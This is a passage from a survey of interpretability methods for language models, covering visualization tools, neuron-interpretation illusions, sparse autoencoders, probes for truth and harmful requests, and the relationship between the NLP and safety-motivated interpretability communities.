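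Their next tool, *Seq2Seq-Vis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2018), was for translation models. It displays each stage of a sentence's translation, including the attention weights, the most probable next words and the alternatives the model considered. It also lists training sentences with similar hidden states. In one session, the model translated a German sentence about journeys that begin when it gets dark in the streets as "The longest journey begins, when it gets to the streets". The hidden state for "dunkel" (dark) resembled those of other uses of the word, and the attention after "gets" was on "dunkel". But the model gave "to" a slightly higher probability than "dark", and its search procedure, which keeps only a few partial translations at each step, dropped "dark". When the user clicked on "dark" to force that word, the model finished the sentence correctly.

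Strobelt and colleagues attributed the error to the search. The test shows that the model could complete the translation once it had the right word, but a higher probability for "dark" would also have prevented the error. Seq2Seq-Vis also lets users overwrite attention weights, so it already allowed a simple form of intervention.

*A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) described BertViz, a tool for visualizing how a transformer such as BERT or GPT-2 attends to a given text. Its head view draws lines between words, with thicker lines for larger attention weights. The model view shows thumbnails of all heads at once. The neuron view shows how each component of a query and a key contributes to their dot product. In one GPT-2 head, attention faded with distance, and a few components seemed to cause most of the fading. Vig suggested altering them to control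 how far back the head attends, but left this to future work.

Attention weights alone do not show what the vectors contain, so Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann (2019) combined an attention view with a search for similar vectors in an annotated corpus in *exBERT*. They masked "escape" in "The girl ran to a local pub to escape the din of her city" and looked up the 50 nearest vectors at each layer. In an early layer, these mostly belonged to punctuation and articles, and about halfway through the network they mostly belonged to verbs. The corpus was a single novel, *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, and another corpus might have produced different neighbours. *VisBERT* (van Aken and Löser, 2020) displays hidden states instead of attention for BERT models that answer questions.

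### Explaining single predictions

*AllenNLP Interpret* (Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues, 2019) provided saliency maps for models built with the AllenNLP library. The user enters a text, and the tool colours each word by the size of its gradient. Besides plain and integrated gradients, it offers SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many slightly noisy copies of the input. For "The ___ rushed to the emergency room to see her patient", BERT gave "nurse" a probability of 47.1% and "doctor" 10.0%, and the map highlighted "her" and "emergency".

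The tool can also test a prediction by changing the text. HotFlip uses gradients to choose a replacement word that changes the output. In a favourable review that ended "I would recommend it to anyone!", replacing "anyone" with "inadequate" made a classifier label the review negative. Input reduction deletes as many words as possible without changing the prediction. One model that labels names needed only "in downtown" to produce the label "location". Both methods show which words affect a prediction, but the altered texts are often ungrammatical and unlike anything users would write.

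Captum, from Facebook AI, offers similar methods for any model written in the PyTorch framework. Given a model, an input and an output to explain, it can assign importance to the input words or to neurons inside the network. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2020), in *Captum*, warned that visual explanations can mislead, and included two measures of their quality. Maximum sensitivity is how much an explanation can change when the input changes slightly. Infidelity measures how badly the importance scores Φ predict the effect of a small random change *I* on the output *F*:

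$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I \cdot \Phi - (F(x) - F(x - I))\big)^2\Big].$$

If the output is $3x_1 + x_2$ and the change is (0.1, 0), the output changes by 0.3. Scores of (3, 1) predict this exactly, while scores of (1, 3) predict 0.1, a squared error of 0.04. In a demonstration with six film reviews, infidelity was 0.00 every time. This doesn't necessarily mean the scores were informative, because scoring every word zero would do just as well wherever small changes hardly affect the output.

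One set of scores is enough to explain a classifier's prediction, but a model that generates text makes a new prediction for every word, and each one requires its own set. *Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023) is a library that computes these scores, mostly with methods from Captum. It produces a table that scores how much each input word influenced each output word, and it counts the words already generated as inputs. When a model translated "The teacher loses her job" into Dutch, it wrote "zijn" (his) for "her". For that prediction, "teacher" scored only 0.03, while the masculine noun "leraar", which the model had already written, scored 0.13. This suggests that the choice of noun contributed to the wrong pronoun, though "her" had the highest score, 0.21.

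### From a head view to an edited sentence

Vig gives an example of how a user might start with an attention map. Given the prompt "The doctor asked the nurse a question. She", GPT-2 continues as if "she" were the nurse. With "He" instead, it continues as if "he" were the doctor. In BertViz's head view, one head has a thick line from "She" to "nurse". With "He", the head's line to "doctor" is thicker than its line to "nurse". The user can conclude that this head's weights vary with the pronoun in these two sentences, but not whether the head affects GPT-2's choice of words.

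Google's Language Interpretability Tool (LIT) lets users test a suspected bias on many sentences. The user writes a short script that loads a model and a dataset, and a browser page shows predictions, accuracy figures, saliency maps and attention, along with an editor for changing examples. Tenney and colleagues loaded a model that decides which person a pronoun refers to, and compared sentences with male and female pronouns side by side. They then selected occupations in which fewer than 25% of workers are women. When the pronoun referred to the person with that occupation, the model was right 83% of the time for male pronouns and 37.5% for female ones.

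This is good evidence that the second model's answers depend on gender stereotypes, but it is not evidence about attention heads or GPT-2. Connecting a head with GPT-2's output requires changing the head's weights, as Vig and colleagues did a year later in their mediation study.

LIT's editor is also useful for checking a saliency map. A BERT classifier correctly judged all 56 film-review sentences in the dataset that contained "not". For the negative sentence "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie", saliency maps highlighted "not" and "ultimate". Deleting "not" made the prediction strongly positive, and replacing "ultimate" with "worst" made it mildly positive. Both words therefore affect this prediction, but showing that the classifier handles negation in general would require many more edited sentences with different kinds of negation.

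### Neurons and their top examples

Dalvi, Nortonsmith and colleagues (2018) worked mainly with translation models to develop *NeuroX*, a toolkit for analyzing individual neurons. The user supplies a trained model and, optionally, labels such as parts of speech. The toolkit ranks neurons by how much they vary, how well they correlate with neurons in other models, or how well they predict the labels. It also lists the words that most activate a given neuron. The user can then switch the neuron off, or set it to another value, and see how the translation changes.

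Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that interpreting a neuron by what its top examples have in common can be badly misleading, because the common feature can change with the dataset. In questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in BERT-base's last layer were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences for the same neuron began with dates, and in novels they were about people taking objects out of pockets and bags.

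The researchers computed vectors for 624,712 sentences from four datasets: the Quora questions, two collections from Wikipedia and the novels. Each sentence's vector was the last layer's output for the symbol that begins every input, and the researchers counted each of the vector's 768 numbers as a neuron. Annotators received ten sentences at a time and looked for a common pattern. The ten were the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction in the vector space, or a random selection. The annotators knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not how they had been chosen.

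| Source of the ten sentences | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern (%) | Only one did (%) | Neither did (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80 | 8 | 12 |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82 | 18 | 0 |
| Random selection | 29 | 14 | 38 | 48 |

Sorting sentences by a neuron's activation clearly produces patterns that would not appear by chance, but sorting them along a random direction does too. The patterns are therefore not evidence that BERT uses individual neurons as units of meaning. They also rarely carried over between datasets, and annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four datasets.

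### What causes the illusion

One of three causes Bolukbasi and colleagues propose is that each dataset covers a narrow range of language and occupies its own region of BERT's vector space. A linear classifier could use the sentence vectors to tell most of the datasets apart. Suppose each vector holds the activations of only two neurons, and the second is positive for Quora questions and negative for Wikipedia sentences. Questions about songs could lie at (0.9, 0.8) and sentences with dates at (0.9, −0.8). Each group might top its dataset's list for the first neuron, although the two groups are far apart.

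However, a neuron's top activations are often stronger in one dataset than in another. For any two datasets, the ranges of a neuron's top ten activations overlapped only 38% of the time. In the remaining cases, all ten sentences from one dataset activated the neuron more strongly than any from the other, which may lack whatever the neuron responds to most.

The second cause is that BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors. If one question about a song has a high value on some neuron, its neighbours probably do too, so the list of top sentences fills up with questions about songs even if the neuron has nothing to do with music. To test this, Bolukbasi and colleagues measured whether the top sentences were about as close to each other as to their nearest neighbours in the full space. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.026 for neurons and directions with a pattern and 0.010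 for those without. The difference is statistically significant overall, but both scores are low. The result supports the explanation but doesn't establish their claim that most of the patterns arise this way.

Unusual sentences contributed to the illusion. In the Quora data, the 1% of sentences farthest from the others took 48% of all top-ten places, and one question about a rap lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. But the illusion persisted when the researchers excluded the most distant 1% or even 10% of sentences.

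The third cause is that people see patterns too readily. One annotator reported 0.56 patterns per set and another 1.6.

Some directions in BERT keep their meaning across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. Within a single dataset, 23% to 30% of word-neuron pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% showed it in all four datasets, which is still far more than chance would produce. They recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets. That would also help with the neighbour search in exBERT and the match lists in LSTMVis, because both depend on the text a user loads.

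### Do the displays help people?

The papers on BertViz, exBERT, AllenNLP Interpret, NeuroX and LIT demonstrate their tools with selected examples and report no controlled user studies. *AttentionViz* (2023), which presents a viewer that displays queries and keys from many texts together, also reports feedback from experts. Strobelt and colleagues tracked visitors to the LSTMVis website, which had about 5,600 users in its first week. Only about 10% of users tried the online demo, and most of those who did stayed with the datasets from the introductory video. These figures measure interest in the tool but don't show whether it improved anyone's judgment of a model.

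The limited evidence suggests caution. In a study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, annotators found convincing patterns for random directions. In a small study by Pruthi and colleagues, students failed to notice a hidden gender bias when they relied on highlighted words.

### Libraries for intervention

BertViz users could see a head's attention weights but could not replace them and rerun the model. Later libraries made such interventions routine. Neel Nanda released TransformerLens in 2022, and groups at Stanford and Northeastern University followed with pyvene and NNsight, respectively. With these libraries, activation patching, which Vig and colleagues used to study gender bias, takes only a few lines of code.

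*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) argues that intervening on a few directions in a model's vectors can also create an interpretability illusion. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that even desirable explanations would count as illusions under the earlier paper's definition. They attribute the illusions reported in practice to that paper's methods of training and evaluating interventions.

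Some of the older tools are no longer used or are overlooked. AllenNLP Interpret depends on AllenNLP, which the Allen Institute stopped developing in 2022. *ConceptTracer* (2026) describes Neuronpedia as the only current application its authors know of for exploring neural representations interactively. Neuronpedia mainly displays features from sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to split a model's vectors into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. *ConceptTracer* instead offers measures that relate individual neurons to predefined concepts, as NeuroX already did in 2018.

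## How the work relates to safety-motivated interpretability

Many people entered mechanistic interpretability because they feared that advanced AI could endanger humanity and hoped that understanding the models would reduce the danger. They use many of the methods that NLP researchers developed for BERT and its predecessors, and the two communities have disagreed about how much of the newer work is original.

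Saphra and Wiegreffe tell the history of both communities. They belong to the NLP side, and Wiegreffe co-wrote the reply to Jain and Wallace's paper on attention. They discussed their paper with Nanda and Chris Olah, who coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", but much of their evidence for the quarrel comes from social media posts by NLP researchers.

### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

In the narrow technical sense, research is mechanistic if it identifies causal steps inside a network that lead from input to output. Some researchers demand a complete chain of such steps. Others apply the word to any study of a model's internals, whether or not it tests causes. The term can also refer to people, either to the community that grew out of Olah's work and AI safety circles or, most loosely, to everyone who works on interpretability. Here is how three studies of BERT and GPT-2 fit the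 four senses that Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish:

| Sense of "mechanistic" | Goldberg's agreement tests | Hewitt and Manning's structural probe | Vig and colleagues' mediation study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds causal mechanisms inside the model | no | no | yes |
| Examines the model's internals | no | yes | yes |
| Comes from the mechanistic interpretability community | no | no | no |
| Belongs to interpretability research | yes | yes | yes |

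The mediation study fits the strictest technical definition of "mechanistic", but people who use the word to refer to a community would leave the study out. In 2024 the NLP researcher Jacob Andreas wrote that the difference seemed to be "mainly a distinction of the authors' social network".

### From image models to language models

Olah and other OpenAI researchers first used the term "mechanistic interpretability" publicly in the Circuits thread, a series of articles about image models published between March 2020 and April 2021. Computer vision then dominated machine learning. Saphra found that, at a leading machine learning conference in 2020, papers citing the main vision conference outnumbered papers citing any ACL conference by more than three to one. Interpretability in vision mostly meant saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter for a prediction, and several studies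 had cast doubt on them. Olah has said more than once that he chose the term to distinguish his work from saliency methods. He and his colleagues examined the weights between neurons to study circuits, which are groups of connected neurons that compute something together.

This approach was new in vision, but in NLP saliency had never been the main method, and researchers had for years been probing representations, reading attention and intervening on neurons. Several of the Circuits researchers moved to Anthropic and turned to language models in 2021. Their stated goal was to "reverse engineer the detailed computations performed by Transformers", which they compared to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

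Until about mid-2023, the new community mostly shared its results on blogs and forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, on chat servers, and at invitation-only workshops. Some members opposed publication because they thought it would speed up dangerous capabilities, while others wanted more contact with academics. Many NLP researchers did not know the community existed. Its newcomers often learned from guides whose reading lists on language models began in 2021 or 2022, after most of the work on BERT.

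The safety community also supplied training and money. In the acknowledgements of *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), one author thanks MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, and two others report support from the Long Term Future Fund and Open Philanthropy, both of which fund work on AI risk.

In a 2022 guide, Nanda did not strictly define mechanistic interpretability but wrote that it "feels distinct" in its culture, its "research taste" and its standards of evidence, as Saphra and Wiegreffe report. The safety aim is a clearer difference. A linguist who wants to know whether BERT represents grammatical number can train a probe for it. Someone worried about a dangerous model may not know in advance what to look for, so Belinkov's complaint that probes find only predefined properties is a bigger problem for safety than for linguistics.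 This helps explain why the newer community has put so much work into methods that need no labels. Alignment researchers disagree about whether understanding a model's internals would make it safer.

### Inheritance, rediscovery and new work

Safety-motivated interpretability inherited activation patching from earlier work, but credit for the technique is disputed. Nanda's guide attributed it to ROME, a 2022 paper by Meng and colleagues on editing facts stored in a language model. But Vig and colleagues had already used it in their 2020 study of gender bias, as had Geiger and colleagues in a paper at that year's BlackboxNLP workshop. Nanda also classed activation patching as mechanistic but ROME, which relies on it, as not mechanistic, which suggests that by then the label no longer depended on the technique alone.

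Rediscovery is harder to prove. In 2023, Belinkov welcomed a paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues on interpreting and controlling models through their representations, but complained that it did not engage with about five years of earlier work. Saphra and Wiegreffe agree that it overlooked direct precedents and better baselines. Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". These complaints show that researchers left out relevant citations, but not whether they had found the ideas independently or picked them up without knowing their source. Nobody has counted how often either happens.

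Induction heads were a new contribution. Suppose a model has read "the red kite flew over the red" and has to predict the next word. Two attention heads in different layers can work together to predict "kite":

1. A head in an earlier layer attends from each word to the one before it and copies information about that word. The vector at "kite" now also encodes that the preceding word was "red".
2. A head in a later layer, the induction head, starts from the second "red" and looks for positions whose preceding word was "red". It gives most of its weight to "kite" and raises the probability that "kite" comes next.

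Clark and colleagues had already found heads in BERT that attend to the previous word, and Kovaleva and colleagues would have classed such heads as diagonal. Studied alone, such a head seems to track only position. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) explained what it contributes to another head, and so accounted for a behaviour that neither could produce alone. Saphra and Wiegreffe consider this step from single heads to pairs an advance, but note that it is not a full explanation. For instance, it leaves open how the model detects that a passage is repeating.

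In December 2023, the BlackboxNLP workshop held a panel on mechanistic interpretability and invited researchers from the newer community. Members of that community had started to publish at general machine learning conferences, but Nanda conceded that they had not made the same effort with NLP venues with similar goals. ACL's preprint policy, which ACL has since changed, had discouraged some of them.

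### Sparse autoencoders and untrained networks

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to reconstruct a model's vectors from a hidden layer. This layer is much wider than the vectors, but only a few of its units are active at a time. Researchers treat each hidden unit, called a latent, as a candidate concept and name it based on the texts that activate it.

Descriptions of latents pose the same problem that Bolukbasi and colleagues found with BERT's neurons, where people saw convincing patterns even in random directions. Because there are tens of thousands of latents, researchers now have a language model write the descriptions and test them automatically. In one test, a model receives a description and texts with certain words marked, and judges whether the marked words are the ones that activate the latent. The result is an AUC, the probability that the model scores a correctly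 marked example higher than an incorrectly marked one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the control that Zhang and Bowman had used on LSTMs. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They then sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder and scored their interpretability automatically. The scores for the trained and randomized versions of the largest model overlapped, although in the smallest models the trained versions scored higher. Scores fell to about chance only in a further control, where every occurrence of a word received a new random embedding.

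The probable explanation also resembles Zhang and Bowman's. Random weights preserve much of a word's identity, so an autoencoder can find a latent that responds only to "dog", which "the word dog" accurately describes. Heap and colleagues checked this by measuring the entropy of each latent's activation across words, which is 0 if the latent responds to a single word. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if the latents became more abstract. In the randomized models, it was mostly lower and did not rise in this way.

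The experiment therefore shows that a high average score is poor evidence that sparse autoencoders have found something the model learned. It doesn't show that they find nothing in trained models. Heap and colleagues shifted their emphasis in this direction. Their paper had an earlier title, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still cites it under that title.

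The problem extends beyond sparse autoencoders. According to BlackboxNLP's summary of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025), probes, saliency methods, sparse autoencoders and causal analysis can all produce plausible explanations of randomly initialized networks. The title refers to a well-known demonstration in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, without the proper statistical correction, found apparent brain activity.

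### Do sparse autoencoders make better probes?

If latents correspond to real concepts, a probe that uses a few of them should learn from fewer examples than one that uses the model's raw vectors. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. They ran each text through Gemma 2 9B, chose the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two answers, and trained a linear probe on them. They compared these probes with methods that used the raw vectors, including an ordinary linear probe and a small neural network.

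They compared two imaginary practitioners, one with only the ordinary methods and one who could also use latents. Each picks the method that does best on validation data and then applies it to the test data. For example, if an ordinary probe has an AUC of 0.90 in validation and 0.91 on the test, and the latent probe has 0.92 and 0.89, the second practitioner picks the latent probe and gets the worse test result. With plenty of balanced training data, the latent probe did best in validation on 14 of the 113 tasks, and having it available slightly lowered the average test score.

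On average, the latents did not help with scarce or unbalanced data either, though these conditions should have favoured them. In separate comparisons with an ordinary linear probe, they did no better when some training labels were wrong, and often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts, for example by being in another language.

Autoencoder latents have readable descriptions, which raw vectors lack. Kantamneni and colleagues trained a probe on eight latents to detect the phrase "living room". One of the latents was for mentions of living rooms, and another was for objects and materials in scientific experiments. A language model ranked the latents by relevance, and a probe restricted to the most relevant one scored 0.024 AUC higher on translated text than the probe with all eight. Kantamneni and colleagues also used latents to find faults in datasets, but simple methods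 without autoencoders gave similar results.

Gallifant and colleagues reported better results, finding that classifiers built on sparse autoencoders outperformed those that use Gemma's hidden state at the last token. But such results depend on the baseline, as they did in the BERT era. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) reports that Kantamneni and colleagues initially found an advantage when they combined latents from many tokens, but that it shrank once they let the ordinary probe combine tokens too. The survey also cautions that this comparison can't explain every disagreement, because the studies differ in models, data and classifiers.

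Researchers' positions on sparse autoencoders no longer divide by community. Nanda co-authored the critical study by Kantamneni and colleagues. Belinkov, a longtime organizer of BlackboxNLP, co-authored a 2025 paper that found latents useful for steering a model's output if researchers select the right ones.

### Probes for truth and harm

Safety researchers use probes to detect things a model may not report, such as whether its answer is false or whether a request is dangerous. The older criticism that a model may not use the information a probe detects matters less here, because a monitor for dangerous requests can work either way. Two other criticisms still matter, since a probe may fail on texts unlike its training data, or may detect words that often appear in dangerous requests rather than the danger itself.

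In 2022, Burns and colleagues proposed finding a "truth direction" in a model's vectors without labels, using the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Marks and Tegmark later reported a truth direction supported by causal interventions. But Levinstein and Herrmann found that truth probes depend on superficial resemblance to their training data and can fail on changes as small as adding a negation.

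Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, suspected that such disagreements persist because a new dataset changes many things at once. They took 500 medical exam questions, paired each with a right and a wrong answer, and had a language model rewrite them in four styles, from textbook prose to internet slang. They then trained linear probes on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to tell right answers from wrong ones, and changed one thing at a time:

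| What differs from the training data | Average fall in AUC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty | 0.03 |
| Writing style | 0.10 |
| Exam collection: MMLU-medical | 0.12 |
| Exam collection: MedMCQA | 0.21 |

The probes transferred well to a new specialty and less well to a new style, but their performance dropped about twice as much on MedMCQA as on a new style. A test with MedMCQA questions rewritten in the format of the training questions showed that format did not explain the larger drop. The gap between the two drops may be somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers used test results to choose the best layer for each style but kept the layer fixed for new collections. The probes also did no better than the much simpler method of asking the model whether the answer is correct and reading the probability it gives to "yes". That weakens the case for using probes to uncover what a model does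 not report, at least on medical exams.

Probes for harmful requests have a similar weakness. Dangerous and harmless requests usually contain different words, so a probe may do little more than detect keywords. Wang and colleagues found in 2026 that classifiers based on word counts matched such probes, and that both failed on new kinds of text. In the October 2026 preprint *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos trained probes on 450 prompts designed to prevent this shortcut. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe, but "How can I kill a person?" is not. On types of prompts held out from training, the probes for four models reached AUCs of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best classifier that used only the text.

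On prompts from other sources, the lead was smaller. The probes scored between 0.67 and 0.84 and the text classifier 0.64. At their default threshold, the probes flagged these shares of the new prompts:

| New prompts | Number | Flagged as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic requests | 655 | 59–81% |
| Harmless requests that sound harmful | 1,319 | 29–42% |
| Ordinary requests | 500 | 0–3% |

The probes evidently respond partly to how dangerous a request sounds. Changing the threshold doesn't fix this. At a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in the original set, the probes caught only 19% to 34% of the new toxic requests. The labels are also imperfect, since they come from the benchmark's own moderation rather than an independent judgment of harm.

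Tsatsos tested probes that separate safe from unsafe prompts on successors of four language models. The probes kept nearly all their accuracy, even though further training on another model's output had turned the direction that separates the two kinds of prompt by 30 to 35 degrees. To check whether this rotation was unusual, Tsatsos borrowed explicitly from Hewitt and Liang and built 38 control directions from irrelevant labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". These turned by similar amounts, so the rotation was not specific to safety.

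### Swapping a carry, and other shared tests

The two communities now also compare methods on a common benchmark. BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* announced a competition based on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that four teams entered ten methods. Open Philanthropy helped fund the work.

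One track was about finding circuits, which here are subsets of a model's components and the connections between them. A typical task is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The evaluators keep the circuit intact, replace the values in the rest of the model with values from a run on a different sentence, and measure how strongly the model still prefers the right answer. With *m* for this preference, *N* for the whole model and ∅ for an empty circuit, the faithfulness of a circuit *C* is

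$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

If the preference for the right answer is 3 for the whole model, −1 for an empty circuit and 2 for the circuit under test, the faithfulness is 3/4. Evaluators calculate faithfulness for circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model. One score measures how far the faithfulness curve is from 1, the value for a perfect imitation of the model. The other is the area under the curve, which is higher for circuits that perform the task well. This area can exceed 1 only if some circuits have a stronger preference for the right answer than the whole model.

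On the Mary and John task with GPT-2, random circuits were 0.75 away from perfect imitation, the best existing methods 0.03 and the best entries 0.02. The existing methods had left little room for improvement. Good results on GPT-2 did not always carry over to other models. One entry that scored 0.02 on GPT-2 scored 0.57 on the same task with Qwen 2.5, where an existing method scored 0.01. An entry that averaged the results of several methods had the largest area under the curve on GPT-2, 2.43 compared with 2.30 for the best existing method. Arad and colleagues concluded that there was no clear winner, because the best method depends on which score is used.

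The other track tests whether a part of a model's vectors plays the role of a variable in a simple algorithm, an approach called causal abstraction. To add 17 and 25, the algorithm adds 7 and 5, writes 2 and carries 1, which gives 42. For 11 and 13 the carry is 0. If we put that 0 into the first sum, the algorithm's answer becomes 32. Researchers swap the part of the model's vector that supposedly encodes the carry in the same way, and count how often the model's answer changes as the algorithm predicts. These are the success rates for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers, on the carry and on three attributes of cities:

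| What researchers swap | Continent (%) | Country (%) | Language (%) | Carry (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole vector | 53 | 47 | 47 | 35 |
| Selected sparse-autoencoder latents | 64 | 50 | 55 | 38 |
| Directions from distributed alignment search | 75 | 58 | 63 | 54 |
| The same, trained with a simple non-linear function | 84 | 70 | 72 | 53 |
| The same, trained with a small neural network | 83 | 70 | 72 | no entry |

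The competition entries, in the last two rows, clearly improved on distributed alignment search for cities but not for the carry. Sparse autoencoders did worse than distributed alignment search throughout, though this test, like CausalGym, favours a method that trains on the effect being measured.

The non-linear entries raise the oldest worry about probes, that a sufficiently powerful mapping could work out from the digits whether a sum needs a carry even if the model never does. Sutter and colleagues proved the general form of this problem, showing that unrestricted mappings can match any network to any algorithm. Arad and colleagues compare it to probes that memorize their labels, and call for more controls before anyone concludes that the new methods found variables the model uses. The simple function did about as well as the neural network, which is somewhat reassuring because it means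 the gains did not depend on the more powerful mapping.

The workshop's programme has also changed. BlackboxNLP's call for its 2026 edition lists mechanistic interpretability among the topics, and the first of the 28 full papers in its *Accepted Papers* for 2025 presents a benchmark for sparse autoencoders. But Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that NLP researchers are more interested in linguistics and formal language theory, while the newer community is more interested in how abilities develop during training.

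The BlackboxNLP organizers added a reproducibility challenge for the 2026 workshop, which is scheduled for 28 October in Budapest. Submissions are due at the end of July. Participants are asked to take a published result and test it against stronger baselines, including random ones, try it on other models, datasets and languages, or remove parts of the method to see which produce the reported gains. The organizers welcome negative results because such results are hard to publish elsewhere. The challenge's reference list includes both Bolukbasi and colleagues' study of BERT and posts from LessWrong.
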